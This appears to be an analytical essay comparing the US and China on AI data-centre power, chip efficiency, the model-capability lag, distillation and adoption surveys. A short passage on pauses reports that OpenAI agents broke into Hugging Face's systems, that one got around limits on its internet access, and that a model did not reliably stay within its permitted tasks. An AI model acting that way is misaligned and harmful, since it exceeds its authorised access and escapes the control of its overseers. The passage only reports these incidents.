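An American data centre can take less than a year to build but much longer to connect to the grid. Dominion Energy, the utility that serves Northern Virginia, said in 2024 that the largest new sites might wait up to seven years. Comparable figures for China are hard to find. Huawei's data centre at Horinger went from cleared land to three working AI buildings in less than three years, but that doesn't show how long it waited for power.

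Some of the demand in the American queue isn't real, because developers often apply in several places for a data centre they mean to build once, and some have no customer yet. By August 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had requests for more than 474 GW, about five times the Texas grid's record demand, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. In September ERCOT put projects totalling 66 GW in its top tier and another 128 GW in a second tier, and excluded 302 GW from its first group study.

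In March, Dylan Patel suggested Texas as a place where developers could avoid much of the red tape. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre that wanted to connect to the state's grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). ERCOT paused its group study the same day and stopped letting data centres of 75 megawatts or more switch on.

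In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. Gas generators need air pollution permits from the agency, so for eight weeks developers could not easily avoid the grid pause by making their own power. The agency resumed issuing permits in mid-November and soon approved one for a $24 billion SpaceX project. The grid pause had not publicly ended by 28 November, and ERCOT's findings were due on 10 December.

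The pause may return in a stricter form. People across Texas had campaigned against data centres over water, pollution and the reliability of the grid. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that Abbott lost his re-election in November to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to keep approvals paused until legislators pass new laws. She takes office in January.

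A few months' delay in one state wouldn't end the United States' lead, and developers can build elsewhere. But if Texas can turn against data centres this quickly, other states could too. Texas regulators are also drafting a standard contract that would make large customers pay the full cost of their connections. That could speed up serious projects by driving speculative ones out of the queue.

### Making power on site

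Patel thinks the United States can find the power anyway. Only three companies make the large, efficient gas turbines that utilities prefer, and Elon Musk has said the wait for some turbine blades extends beyond 2030. But data centres can also use converted aircraft engines, ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. Patel counts 16 manufacturers of gas-fuelled generators whose orders from data centres total hundreds of gigawatts. He expects about half of the data-centre capacity added at the end of the decade to run on power generated on site.

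This power costs more, but AI companies can easily afford it. An efficient gas plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and the alternatives cost up to $3,500. For a one-gigawatt data centre that costs $50 billion, the difference is at most $2 billion. Patel estimates that doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 an hour to $1.50.

The grid also has room for more data centres for most of the year. American demand averages about 480 GW, while Patel puts the grid's size at about 1,000 GW. Some of that capacity is wind and solar, and utilities need the rest for the hottest days. If batteries and small gas plants helped meet demand on those days, he thinks data centres could use another 200 GW, though he admits the regulations would be hard to change.

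The IEA is less optimistic. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports the IEA's estimate that on-site gas generators could supply data centres worldwide with 15 to 27 GW by 2030. But TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports that in August 2026 the IEA found plans for about 180 GW of new gas plants linked to American data centres. Some of these plants would supply the grid instead, and many may never be built.

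Orders and plans are poor evidence of how fast workers can install the equipment. Large transformers often take two years or more to arrive. A 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas, employed about 5,000 people at its peak, so building 100 GW at once would take more than 400,000 workers. The United States has about 800,000 electricians. Patel calls labour a "humongous constraint", and expects companies to ease it by ordering whole sections of data centres from factories in Asia. Some of those factories are in China, which could restrict exports of data centre equipment as it has restricted exports of rare earths.

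Forecasts of US electricity demand also cast doubt on how quickly the new chips will start running. The US Energy Information Administration expected demand to grow by only 53 TWh in 2026 and 131 TWh in 2027. The 20 GW of computing equipment that Patel expects American data centres to add in 2026 would use about 175 TWh a year if it ran nonstop, excluding cooling. Some sites will open late in the year, and few run at full load all the time, but the gap is large enough to suggest that either the official forecast is too low or Patel's figure is too high.

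### China's spare power

China's power stations ran for an average of 2,406 hours in the first ten months of 2026, about a third of the time and 214 hours less than a year earlier, according to WAM's *China's installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026). Part of the decline comes from solar panels, which don't work at night. But China has also kept building coal and gas plants while using them less. Output from these plants fell in 2025 for the first time in a decade and was down another 0.1% in the year through October, according to The Business Times' *China's fossil fuel power tips towards annual drop on green boom* (2026).

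China has about 1,500 GW of these plants. Raising their average utilisation by 5 percentage points would supply another 75 GW on average, about three times the average use of American data centres. China would have to burn more coal, and data centres might have to cut back on summer evenings, when the plants are needed to meet peak demand.

Much of China's cheapest power is far from its users, because the best sites for wind and solar are in the north and west, while most people and firms are in the east. The government has been encouraging companies to build data centres in the west since 2022. Serving users in the east from there adds a few hundredths of a second to each answer, which wouldn't matter for an AI worker that spends an hour on a task. The delay would matter more for a robot that had to react instantly, but such a robot would probably carry its own chip.

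Wind and solar farms sometimes have to switch off, which is known as curtailment, because the grid can't carry or use all their power. AI data centres could use this power, which would otherwise go to waste. But a data centre that ran only on spare solar power might leave its chips idle for three-quarters of the day, and China is short of chips. Batteries or coal would have to cover the other hours. China plans to have 2,800 GW of wind and solar by 2030, according to Carbon Brief's *What does China's 15th 'five-year plan' for renewables mean for climate change?* (2026), and the same plan aims to make them more reliable and easier for the grid to absorb.

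Some Chinese data centres have stood idle even though they had power and chips. In 2025 Chinese media reported that as much as 80% of the country's newly built AI computing capacity was unused. Local governments and investors had rushed to build data centres without customers, often with chips poorly suited to the newest models. Rising demand for AI may have filled some of them since. Still, China has built data centres faster than it could use them, so construction and electricity are unlikely to hold it back.

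### What Huawei gets for its electricity

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 shows how a company can use electricity to make up for weaker chips. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which has 72 Blackwell chips. The Huawei system connects 384 Ascend 910C chips, each about a third as fast as a Blackwell. Together they perform 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second (300 petaflops), almost twice as many as the Nvidia system.

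The extra performance takes a lot of power. The chips fill 12 racks, with another four for networking, and exchange data through 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light. Patel and colleagues estimate that the whole system draws 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's, and 2.5 times as much per operation. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives slightly lower ratios, along with the power figures in the table.

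An H100 performs about one quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, so a million of them perform about a billion trillion. The last row adds 25% for cooling and electrical losses, the midpoint of Patel's estimate of 20–30%.

| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per system | 72 | 384 |
| Performance | about 180 petaflops | 300 petaflops |
| Power per system | 145 kW | 559 kW |
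| Power per trillion operations a second | 0.81 watts | 1.87 watts |
| Systems for one million H100-equivalents | about 5,600 | about 3,300 |
| Chips for one million H100-equivalents | 400,000 | 1.28 million |
| Power for one million H100-equivalents | 0.81 GW | 1.87 GW |
| With cooling and losses | 1.0 GW | 2.3 GW |

The Huawei systems need an extra 1.3 GW, less than 1% of the 160 GW that the power plants China added in 2025 could supply on average. At that rate, China adds that much power about every three days. The extra electricity would cost only about $900 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

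China has ample electricity to run inefficient chips, but that doesn't make up for a shortage of chips. Matching the computing power of a million Nvidia H100s would take 1.28 million Ascend 910Cs, nearly as many as all the Ascend chips Huawei makes in a year. AI Futures Project estimates that Huawei's CloudMatrix needs about twice the wafer area and twice the memory area of Nvidia's system for the same computing power and memory bandwidth. CloudMatrix used Taiwanese wafers and South Korean memory, and the penalty could grow as Huawei switches to Chinese ones.

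Low electricity prices don't help much either, because electricity is a small part of the cost of a data centre. Plentiful power is more useful, because it lets China keep old chips running. An American company with a fixed power supply might replace its H100s with newer chips that do more work per watt, while a Chinese company could run both. This would add to China's computing power, but only as long as the old chips lasted.

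### When power would run short

AI Futures Project expects the United States to find enough power through 2028 but is less confident about the 2030s. In some places in the country, chips are already unused for lack of power. Power becomes the binding constraint nationally only when chip deliveries grow faster than the country can connect or build power supplies for them.

Patel's estimate implies that American data centres need about 25 GW of new power in 2026, including cooling and losses. If world chip output grows by ten gigawatts a year, as in the earlier worked example, and the United States gets 72% of it, American data centres will need another 27 GW in 2027, 36 GW in 2028 and 54 GW in 2030. If the country can't add power much faster than in 2026, power would start to limit it in 2027 or 2028. The later date seems more likely, because a memory shortage will probably hold back chip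 output until then.

If Patel is right about generation on site, the lack of EUV machines will become a tighter limit than electricity. In its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, the IEA expects packaging, memory and power equipment to stay scarce in the coming years, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). It expects the world to add about 120 GW of data centres by the end of the decade, just over half of what the chips in the worked example would need. If the IEA is right, either those chips won't all be made or many will have to wait for power.

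China would reach its electricity limit later. If it gave AI a fifth of the 160 GW that a year's new plants could produce, it could power about 14 million more H100-equivalents a year at CloudMatrix's efficiency. That is ten times what China added in 2026 and within the range of Epoch AI's optimistic case for Huawei in 2030. Power is unlikely to limit Chinese AI before the early 2030s, and newer chips or the spare coal plants could delay that limit further.

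Even if power limited the United States first, the country wouldn't immediately lose its lead in computing power. With 25 GW of new power a year, it could run another 25 million H100-equivalents at the GB200's efficiency, and more with newer chips. Huawei's optimistic total for 2030 is 12 to 18 million. American companies could also put some of their chips in countries such as Australia, India and Malaysia, where Patel says data centres are going up faster than before. Electricity would put China ahead in computing power only if Chinese chip output kept growing quickly into the 2030s while American power construction stayed near its 2026 pace.

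Electricity could matter sooner outside data centres if transformative AI led to a rapid expansion of factories and robots, which would also need power. American industry uses roughly 1,000 TWh a year. China's electricity use grows by that much in about two years, while the United States would take about twelve years at its 2025 pace.

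## How long a lead in models lasts

In 2026 the best Chinese models have mostly been as good as the best American models of six to eight months earlier, a slightly longer gap than the three to six months that AI Futures Project forecast. A delay of that length in getting transformative AI would be short compared with a rollout that might take years. But China has kept the gap short partly by learning from American models that were sold to the public, and the inventor of transformative AI might not sell it to anyone.

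### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Every model to top the index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Open-weight models have recently trailed by less on the same index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared the best of them with the best closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. The open models were four months behind on average from January to May 2026, up from three months in an October 2025 study. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

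A lead in points is hard to convert into months because the top score rises in jumps. Epoch AI gives 151.6 points to Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Beijing company Moonshot released in April 2026. That beats GPT-5, released eight months earlier, but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. So Kimi K2.6 was between five and eight months behind, more than the four-month average. The scores are also uncertain. GPT-5.5 scored almost 7 points higher than Kimi K2.6, but their margins of error overlap.

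The strongest open models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese, so the open-model figures are a rough guide to China. The match is inexact because OpenAI and Google have also released open models, and Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed.

In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI used a method from exam design that estimates each model's capability and each task's difficulty from benchmark results. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which means it would succeed more than nine times in ten on a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving.

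By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 looked only two months behind, mainly because the company chose different tests. On one maths competition, GPT-5.5 scored 99% and V4 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 scored 44%. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, deliberately or not, but not to a test they have never seen.

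*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, reported in October that the performance gap had shrunk to around 3%, the lowest on record. This could be consistent with a lag of seven or eight months. When two models both score close to 100%, the difference between their scores must be small, even if they are far apart on harder work.

### Cyberattacks and paid work

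The UK's AI Security Institute tested open models on cyberattacks, where being first might matter soonest. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

One part of the test has 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and each model gets five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as American models from four months earlier. The other part simulates attacks on computer networks. The main simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 only matched a model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old American model that wasn't among the best at hacking even when it was new. The simulated networks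 have no active defenders, so the results don't show how any of these models would do against a well-protected target.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, did better. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest American models managed six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI also tested the models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

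American models made unusually large gains in hacking in April, and Kimi K3 had clearly not matched them by July. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

A model that is half a year behind can still be good enough to use. Epoch AI got GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2026) claims that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the stock market panic it caused in January 2025. SemiAnalysis thinks GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic's customers pay for. If so, Chinese models have caught up more in usefulness than their benchmark scores suggest.

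They are also cheap. At list prices, a full attempt at AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. A low price helps a country deploy a system widely if it is capable enough.

The gap may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested in late November that the gap could reach nine months, because American companies were making their models harder to copy and Chinese companies were finding it harder to rent chips abroad. Zhipu had reportedly delayed releases because it lacked chips. On an index run by the firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, though, which accounts for some of the difference.

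### How China keeps up

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. It estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind the United States, instead of six or seven, if it had no American models and methods to follow.

Published research is the easiest for rivals to copy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small team of academics nearly reproduced within seven months. Knowing that something is possible can also be enough to persuade a company to spend money on it. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, several other companies built their own reasoning models within months.

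Reading isn't enough to catch up, however. Even a company that knew exactly what to do might need three months for a new training run, and the leader would move further ahead in that time. American companies can learn from China too, since most Chinese developers publish their models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers in the two countries engage with Chinese open models at similar rates.

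Distillation probably helps China more, because it mainly benefits whoever is behind. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, while several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude. For comparison, developers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens.

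Experiments with R1 also show the limits of distillation. R1 scored 80% on a difficult maths competition. A distilled model that uses nearly as many parameters for each token scored 73%, but one that uses about 25 times fewer scored only 29%. A Chinese company therefore couldn't expect to match a huge American system by distilling it into a model small enough to make up for its shortage of chips. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company reach similar abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. The company would still have to do its own training by trial and error, which is how models learn much of their reasoning.

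People also carry ideas between companies, and they move in both directions. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and that more and more of them are staying to work there. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was setting up a business in China.

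Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would shorten the lag most, because the thief could run the model at once. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fit on an ordinary hard drive. There is much less public evidence of such theft than of distillation, but a company might not notice it or want to admit it. Having the weights wouldn't show the thief how to train the next model or provide the chips to run millions of copies.

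*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a simple model to show how these routes combine. Each route has some chance of succeeding each month, and the chances add up. Suppose China's own research would take 14 months on average to produce an equivalent system, and all the ways of following the United States, taken together, would also take 14 months. The combined chance is then one in seven each month, so the average wait is seven months. If American companies halved the chance of following successfully, the average wait would rise to a little over nine months. If they prevented following completely, it would be 14 months. In practice the routes overlap, because a company that distils a model also improves its own research, but the calculation shows why closing some of them might add only a couple of months.

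### When the best models stay private

An American company that invented transformative AI might use it privately for months before selling access. Chinese companies couldn't distil it during that time, but they could still hire the company's researchers or steal the model's weights.

ChinaTalk considers a scenario in which American laboratories keep working at full speed but delay the release of each new model by another six months to test its safety. Chinese laboratories would then have to wait about six months longer to learn from each one. The gap between the two countries' best models, including unreleased ones, would probably stay the same or widen, even though the best models on sale in each country might look more alike.

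Holding a system back also delays its deployment. If an American company waited six months and this delayed China by six months too, the order of deployment would stay the same. The United States would gain only if it used the system in the meantime, for example in its armed forces.

Secrecy may also hurt defenders more than attackers. Commey points out that withholding a model only delays those who have no other way to get something similar. In his basic example, a sophisticated adversary gets an equivalent after about 13 months on average, while hospitals and small firms take about 17. These figures are assumptions, but a foreign intelligence service plainly has more ways to get a similar model than a hospital does.

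The US government has already tried to control who can use a model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed licences before giving any foreign person, including those living in the United States, access to its two most advanced models, apparently Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

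Woodward and Rogoyski base this on briefings by a law firm and an industry group, not on the department's letter, so the exact terms are uncertain. The restriction evidently didn't keep Anthropic's best models off the market for long, because Fable 5.2 was the leading public model by November.

Licences of this kind would affect China less than their breadth suggests. Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese companies, so the main effect would be on foreign middlemen who resell access. American companies would also lose foreign revenue that helps pay for their chips, and allied countries would have a reason to use Chinese open models, which nobody can switch off.

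### What a pause would change

Some American companies have already slowed down. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks in internal tests.

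These pauses did not visibly reduce the American lead. A country's lead depends on its best laboratory, and Anthropic kept releasing better models while OpenAI held back. A pause by every American company would be riskier. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. The measured gap would allow a slowdown of about seven months, less than the extra year or two he hoped to gain, so he would need either a longer lead or China's cooperation.

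Others think that even seven months is too much to give up. David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that every month counted. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. If they always want a larger lead, they will never be willing to give any of it up.

ChinaTalk is more optimistic about slowing down, because China would have less to follow. It also notes that each step up in ability takes several times more computing power, so a company that gave up a large share of its chips would fall behind less than one might expect. Giving up half would delay a company by only six months, according to the earlier rough calculation.

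A complete stop would set the United States back further. Suppose American progress stopped for a year with China seven months behind. China could catch up in the first seven months, then would have five months to move ahead with no one to follow. If it kept up its speed, it would finish the year five months ahead. If its speed halved once it had caught up, it would finish two and a half months ahead.

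The table shows how a pause might affect deployment if the United States stops just before inventing transformative AI and China continues at the same pace, inventing it independently seven months later. The rollout times are hypothetical and are the same with or without the pause.

| Rollout times | No pause | Only the US pauses for a year | Both pause for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 4 years, China 6 | US first, by 2 years 7 months | US first, by 1 year 7 months | US first, by 2 years 7 months |
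| Both 5 years | US first, by 7 months | China first, by 5 months | US first, by 7 months |
| US 8 years, China 5 | China first, by 2 years 5 months | China first, by 3 years 5 months | China first, by 2 years 5 months |

An American pause would change the order only in the middle row, where the two countries would otherwise deploy within a year of each other. If only China paused, the United States would gain a year in every row, but China would still deploy first in the last row.

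The middle row also assumes that China can invent the system without an American one to follow. If it couldn't, the pause would delay both countries by a year and the order would stay the same. China has not led the frontier since at least 2023, but DeepSeek has developed important training methods of its own. It would be risky to assume that China could never invent the system on its own.

If the United States kept adding chips and data centres during a year-long pause in research, it would have more of them when it got the system. In the first row, that might cut the American rollout from four years to three and make up for the whole pause. It would help much less in the last row, where slow adoption holds the country back, although firms could use the year to learn to work with the models they already had.

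A joint pause would be safer for the American lead in models than a pause by American companies alone, but it would also give Chinese chipmakers another year to catch up. Each government would want proof that the other had stopped, and algorithm research is much easier to hide than a huge training run. After Trump and Xi met in September, the two governments announced an AI dialogue, and Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. Such talks could eventually lead to a joint pause, but they don't limit anyone's training, and Trump opposes a slowdown. For now, another pause by one or two American companies is much more likely than one by both countries.

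## How fast each economy puts AI to work

Chinese companies have been matching American models about seven months later. How much that delay matters depends on how long firms, hospitals and ministries then take to put a system to work. Americans seem to do this faster in offices and the Chinese in factories, but the evidence is patchy because hardly anyone has asked people in both countries the same questions.

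### Why factories took forty years to use electricity well

Thomas Edison's first commercial power station opened in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and they didn't pass half until around 1919. Narayanan and Kapoor point to this delay of about 40 years. The economist Paul David dated the rise in factory productivity to the 1920s, according to *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

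A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft to each machine, so the machines had to stand close to it, even if that didn't suit the order of the work. Most of the first owners to buy an electric motor replaced the steam engine with it and kept the shaft. This saved a little fuel, but the large gains came when every machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, spread them out on a single floor and stop one without stopping the rest. But that usually meant building a new factory and retraining the workers, and owners whose old factories still made money had little reason to hurry.

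A bank that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is in much the same position as those early owners. To gain more, it has to put its records in a form AI can use, decide who is responsible for mistakes, retrain people, and drop steps that exist only because humans used to do the work. It pays for all this before it sees any benefit, so its productivity may fall at first.

Software companies were among the first to use AI heavily, and they have already run into this problem. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. If writing code is 36% of the work of releasing a program and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, the whole job takes 77% as long, so a company can release 30% more. Even instant coding would raise releases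 by only 56%, unless the company also sped up testing, design and decisions about what to build.

### Ding's theory of diffusion and power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks delays like these help decide which countries become powerful. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that historians pay too much attention to who invents a technology or dominates a new industry. Technologies with many uses, such as electricity and computers, make a country richer only after much of its economy has adopted them. That takes decades, so a country that adopts them widely can overtake the one that invented them.

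Ding's examples come from past industrial revolutions. Before the First World War Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead economically because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through far more industries. In the 1980s Japan beat American companies in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many people expected its economy to become the world's largest. It never did, and Ding thinks one reason is that American firms used computers more widely. He attributes successful diffusion largely to education that trains many ordinary engineers, not just a scientific elite.

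When Ding applied this theory to China, he found what he calls a diffusion deficit. He split the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into measures of innovation and measures of diffusion. China's average rank was about 14th for innovation but about 47th for diffusion. In 2018, American companies used cloud computing at more than twice the Chinese rate. Around 30 Chinese universities had at least one researcher who had recently published at a leading AI conference, compared with more than 150 American ones. Ding compares China with the Soviet Union, whose scientists did excellent work that its factories seldom used.

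Most of this evidence is older than ChatGPT. National averages also make China look slow because its poorer provinces are far behind cities such as Shenzhen. China has adopted some products, including mobile payments and electric cars, faster than most rich countries. But a shop can accept mobile payments without changing much else, so that success is weak evidence of how quickly a hospital could reorganise around AI. The shortage of university experts may matter less now that office workers can give AI instructions in plain language.

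China's government seems to share Ding's view that diffusion matters most. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the AI Plus plan in August 2025, covering science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. Its targets for the "penetration" of AI agents and smart devices are above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030.

Rhodium Group considers these targets vague and hard to quantify. The plan doesn't define penetration, so officials could count people, firms or devices. If they count people, China may be on track. It had 602 million users of generative AI at the end of 2025 and more than 700 million by June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026). At that pace, 70% of the population would be using it in late 2027. But phone makers could get China most of the way to 70% by adding an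 assistant to their next update, without changing how any factory or office works.

### What the surveys count

The best American figures come from the Census Bureau, which asks a large sample of employers every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that 17.3% said yes in early November 2025, about 22% in July 2026 and 24.6% in early October. If that rise of about 8 percentage points a year continued, half of American employers would be using AI by late 2029.

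Firms have predicted their own AI adoption fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9% expected to be using AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the actual share by June was in line with this. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and May, 20–23% expected to be using it six months later. By November, 25% were using it, so adoption has recently been a little faster than firms expected.

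Comparisons over longer periods are unreliable because the U.S. Census Bureau changed its survey question. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and then it began asking about any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) found that among firms with at least 250 employees, the share answering yes rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026. The new wording probably accounts for most of that increase.

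In October 2026 the bureau had to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" under an order by President Trump. The share of firms that didn't know whether they used it then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The share that said yes hardly changed.

Other American surveys give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure of 18% for late 2025 with a survey in which 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. An Atlanta Fed survey of executives gave 78%. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) explains that the Census Bureau counts a ten-person landscaping company the same as a huge bank, while the Atlanta Fed gives more weight to firms with more employees.

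Weighting by employment can't be the whole explanation. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that it raises the bureau's own figure for AI use only from 18% to 32%. Senior executives may know about uses that the person filling in the Census form missed, or they may exaggerate.

The table also includes a Gallup poll that 24 Chasa cites and an index based on AI spending by customers of Ramp, a corporate card company. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) provides the index. The Chinese figures come from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body, as reported in Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) and Global Times' *China's daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026).

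| Survey | Who counts as a user | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, October 2026 | American employers of any size | 24.6% |
| Census Bureau, winter 2025–26 | American employers, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | American workers using generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | Ramp's business customers that pay for AI | Over 50% |
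| Gallup, May 2026 | American employees using AI at work | 52% |
| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | American firms, weighted by employment | 78% |
| CNNIC, June 2026 | People in China using generative AI for any purpose | Over 50% |
| CNNIC, 2026 | Chinese manufacturers above a minimum size | Over 30% |

Larger Chinese manufacturers report about as much AI use as American firms of roughly similar size, counting all industries. The table's figures of over 30% for Chinese manufacturers and 24.6% for American employers don't show that China leads, because the Chinese figure covers only manufacturers with yearly revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) and leaves out millions of small workshops. In Willison's chart, 28% of American firms with 50 to 99 employees use AI, as do 34% of those with 100 to 249.

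The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that American manufacturers use AI less than average. Chinese manufacturers may therefore be somewhat ahead of them. In Ramp's data, however, manufacturing ranks third of seven industries in AI use, behind information and finance, though the manufacturers that use Ramp may not be typical.

*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) cites a 2024 survey of executives in both countries by the software company SAS. In China, 83% of organisations regularly used generative AI, compared with 65% in the United States. But 24% of American organisations had built it deeply into their work, compared with 19% in China. The survey is old, and executives in the two countries may not mean the same thing by deep use. Still, it suggests that trying AI sooner doesn't always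 lead to reorganising around it sooner.

### Office work

American workers probably use AI more for office work than Chinese workers do. About a third of China's generative AI users use it to write work summaries, meeting minutes or slides, according to Global Times' *China’s generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1* (2026). That is about 230 million people, equivalent to about 30% of the country's employed population. The comparable American figure is between 41% and 52% of workers. The Chinese estimate is rough because it includes students and misses people who use AI only for other office work.

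The two countries differ much more in spending. China's market for business AI agents was worth 21.2 billion yuan (about $3 billion) in 2025. At the rate Dylan Patel estimated for March 2026, Anthropic alone would earn that much in less than two months.

Chinese companies have long been reluctant to pay for business software. Many prefer systems built to order, and cheap office labour gives them less reason to automate. American companies already rent most of their software through the cloud, so suppliers can add AI to products these companies use every day. Chinese demand may be growing, though. During the Double 11 shopping festival in November, the livestreamer Li Jiaqi helped sell 100,000 monthly memberships of Alibaba's AI office tool in half an hour. But monthly memberships are easy to cancel, and individuals rather than companies may have bought most of them.

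American firms are still far from reorganising around AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Most of their firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on jobs or productivity over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. In a larger version of the survey from October, described by 24 Chasa, executives thought AI had added just 0.2% a year to productivity.

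Small firms show the same gap between using AI and relying on it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of the owners Goldman Sachs surveyed in August used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Those surveyed were former participants in Goldman's small-business programme, who are probably keener on new tools than most owners.

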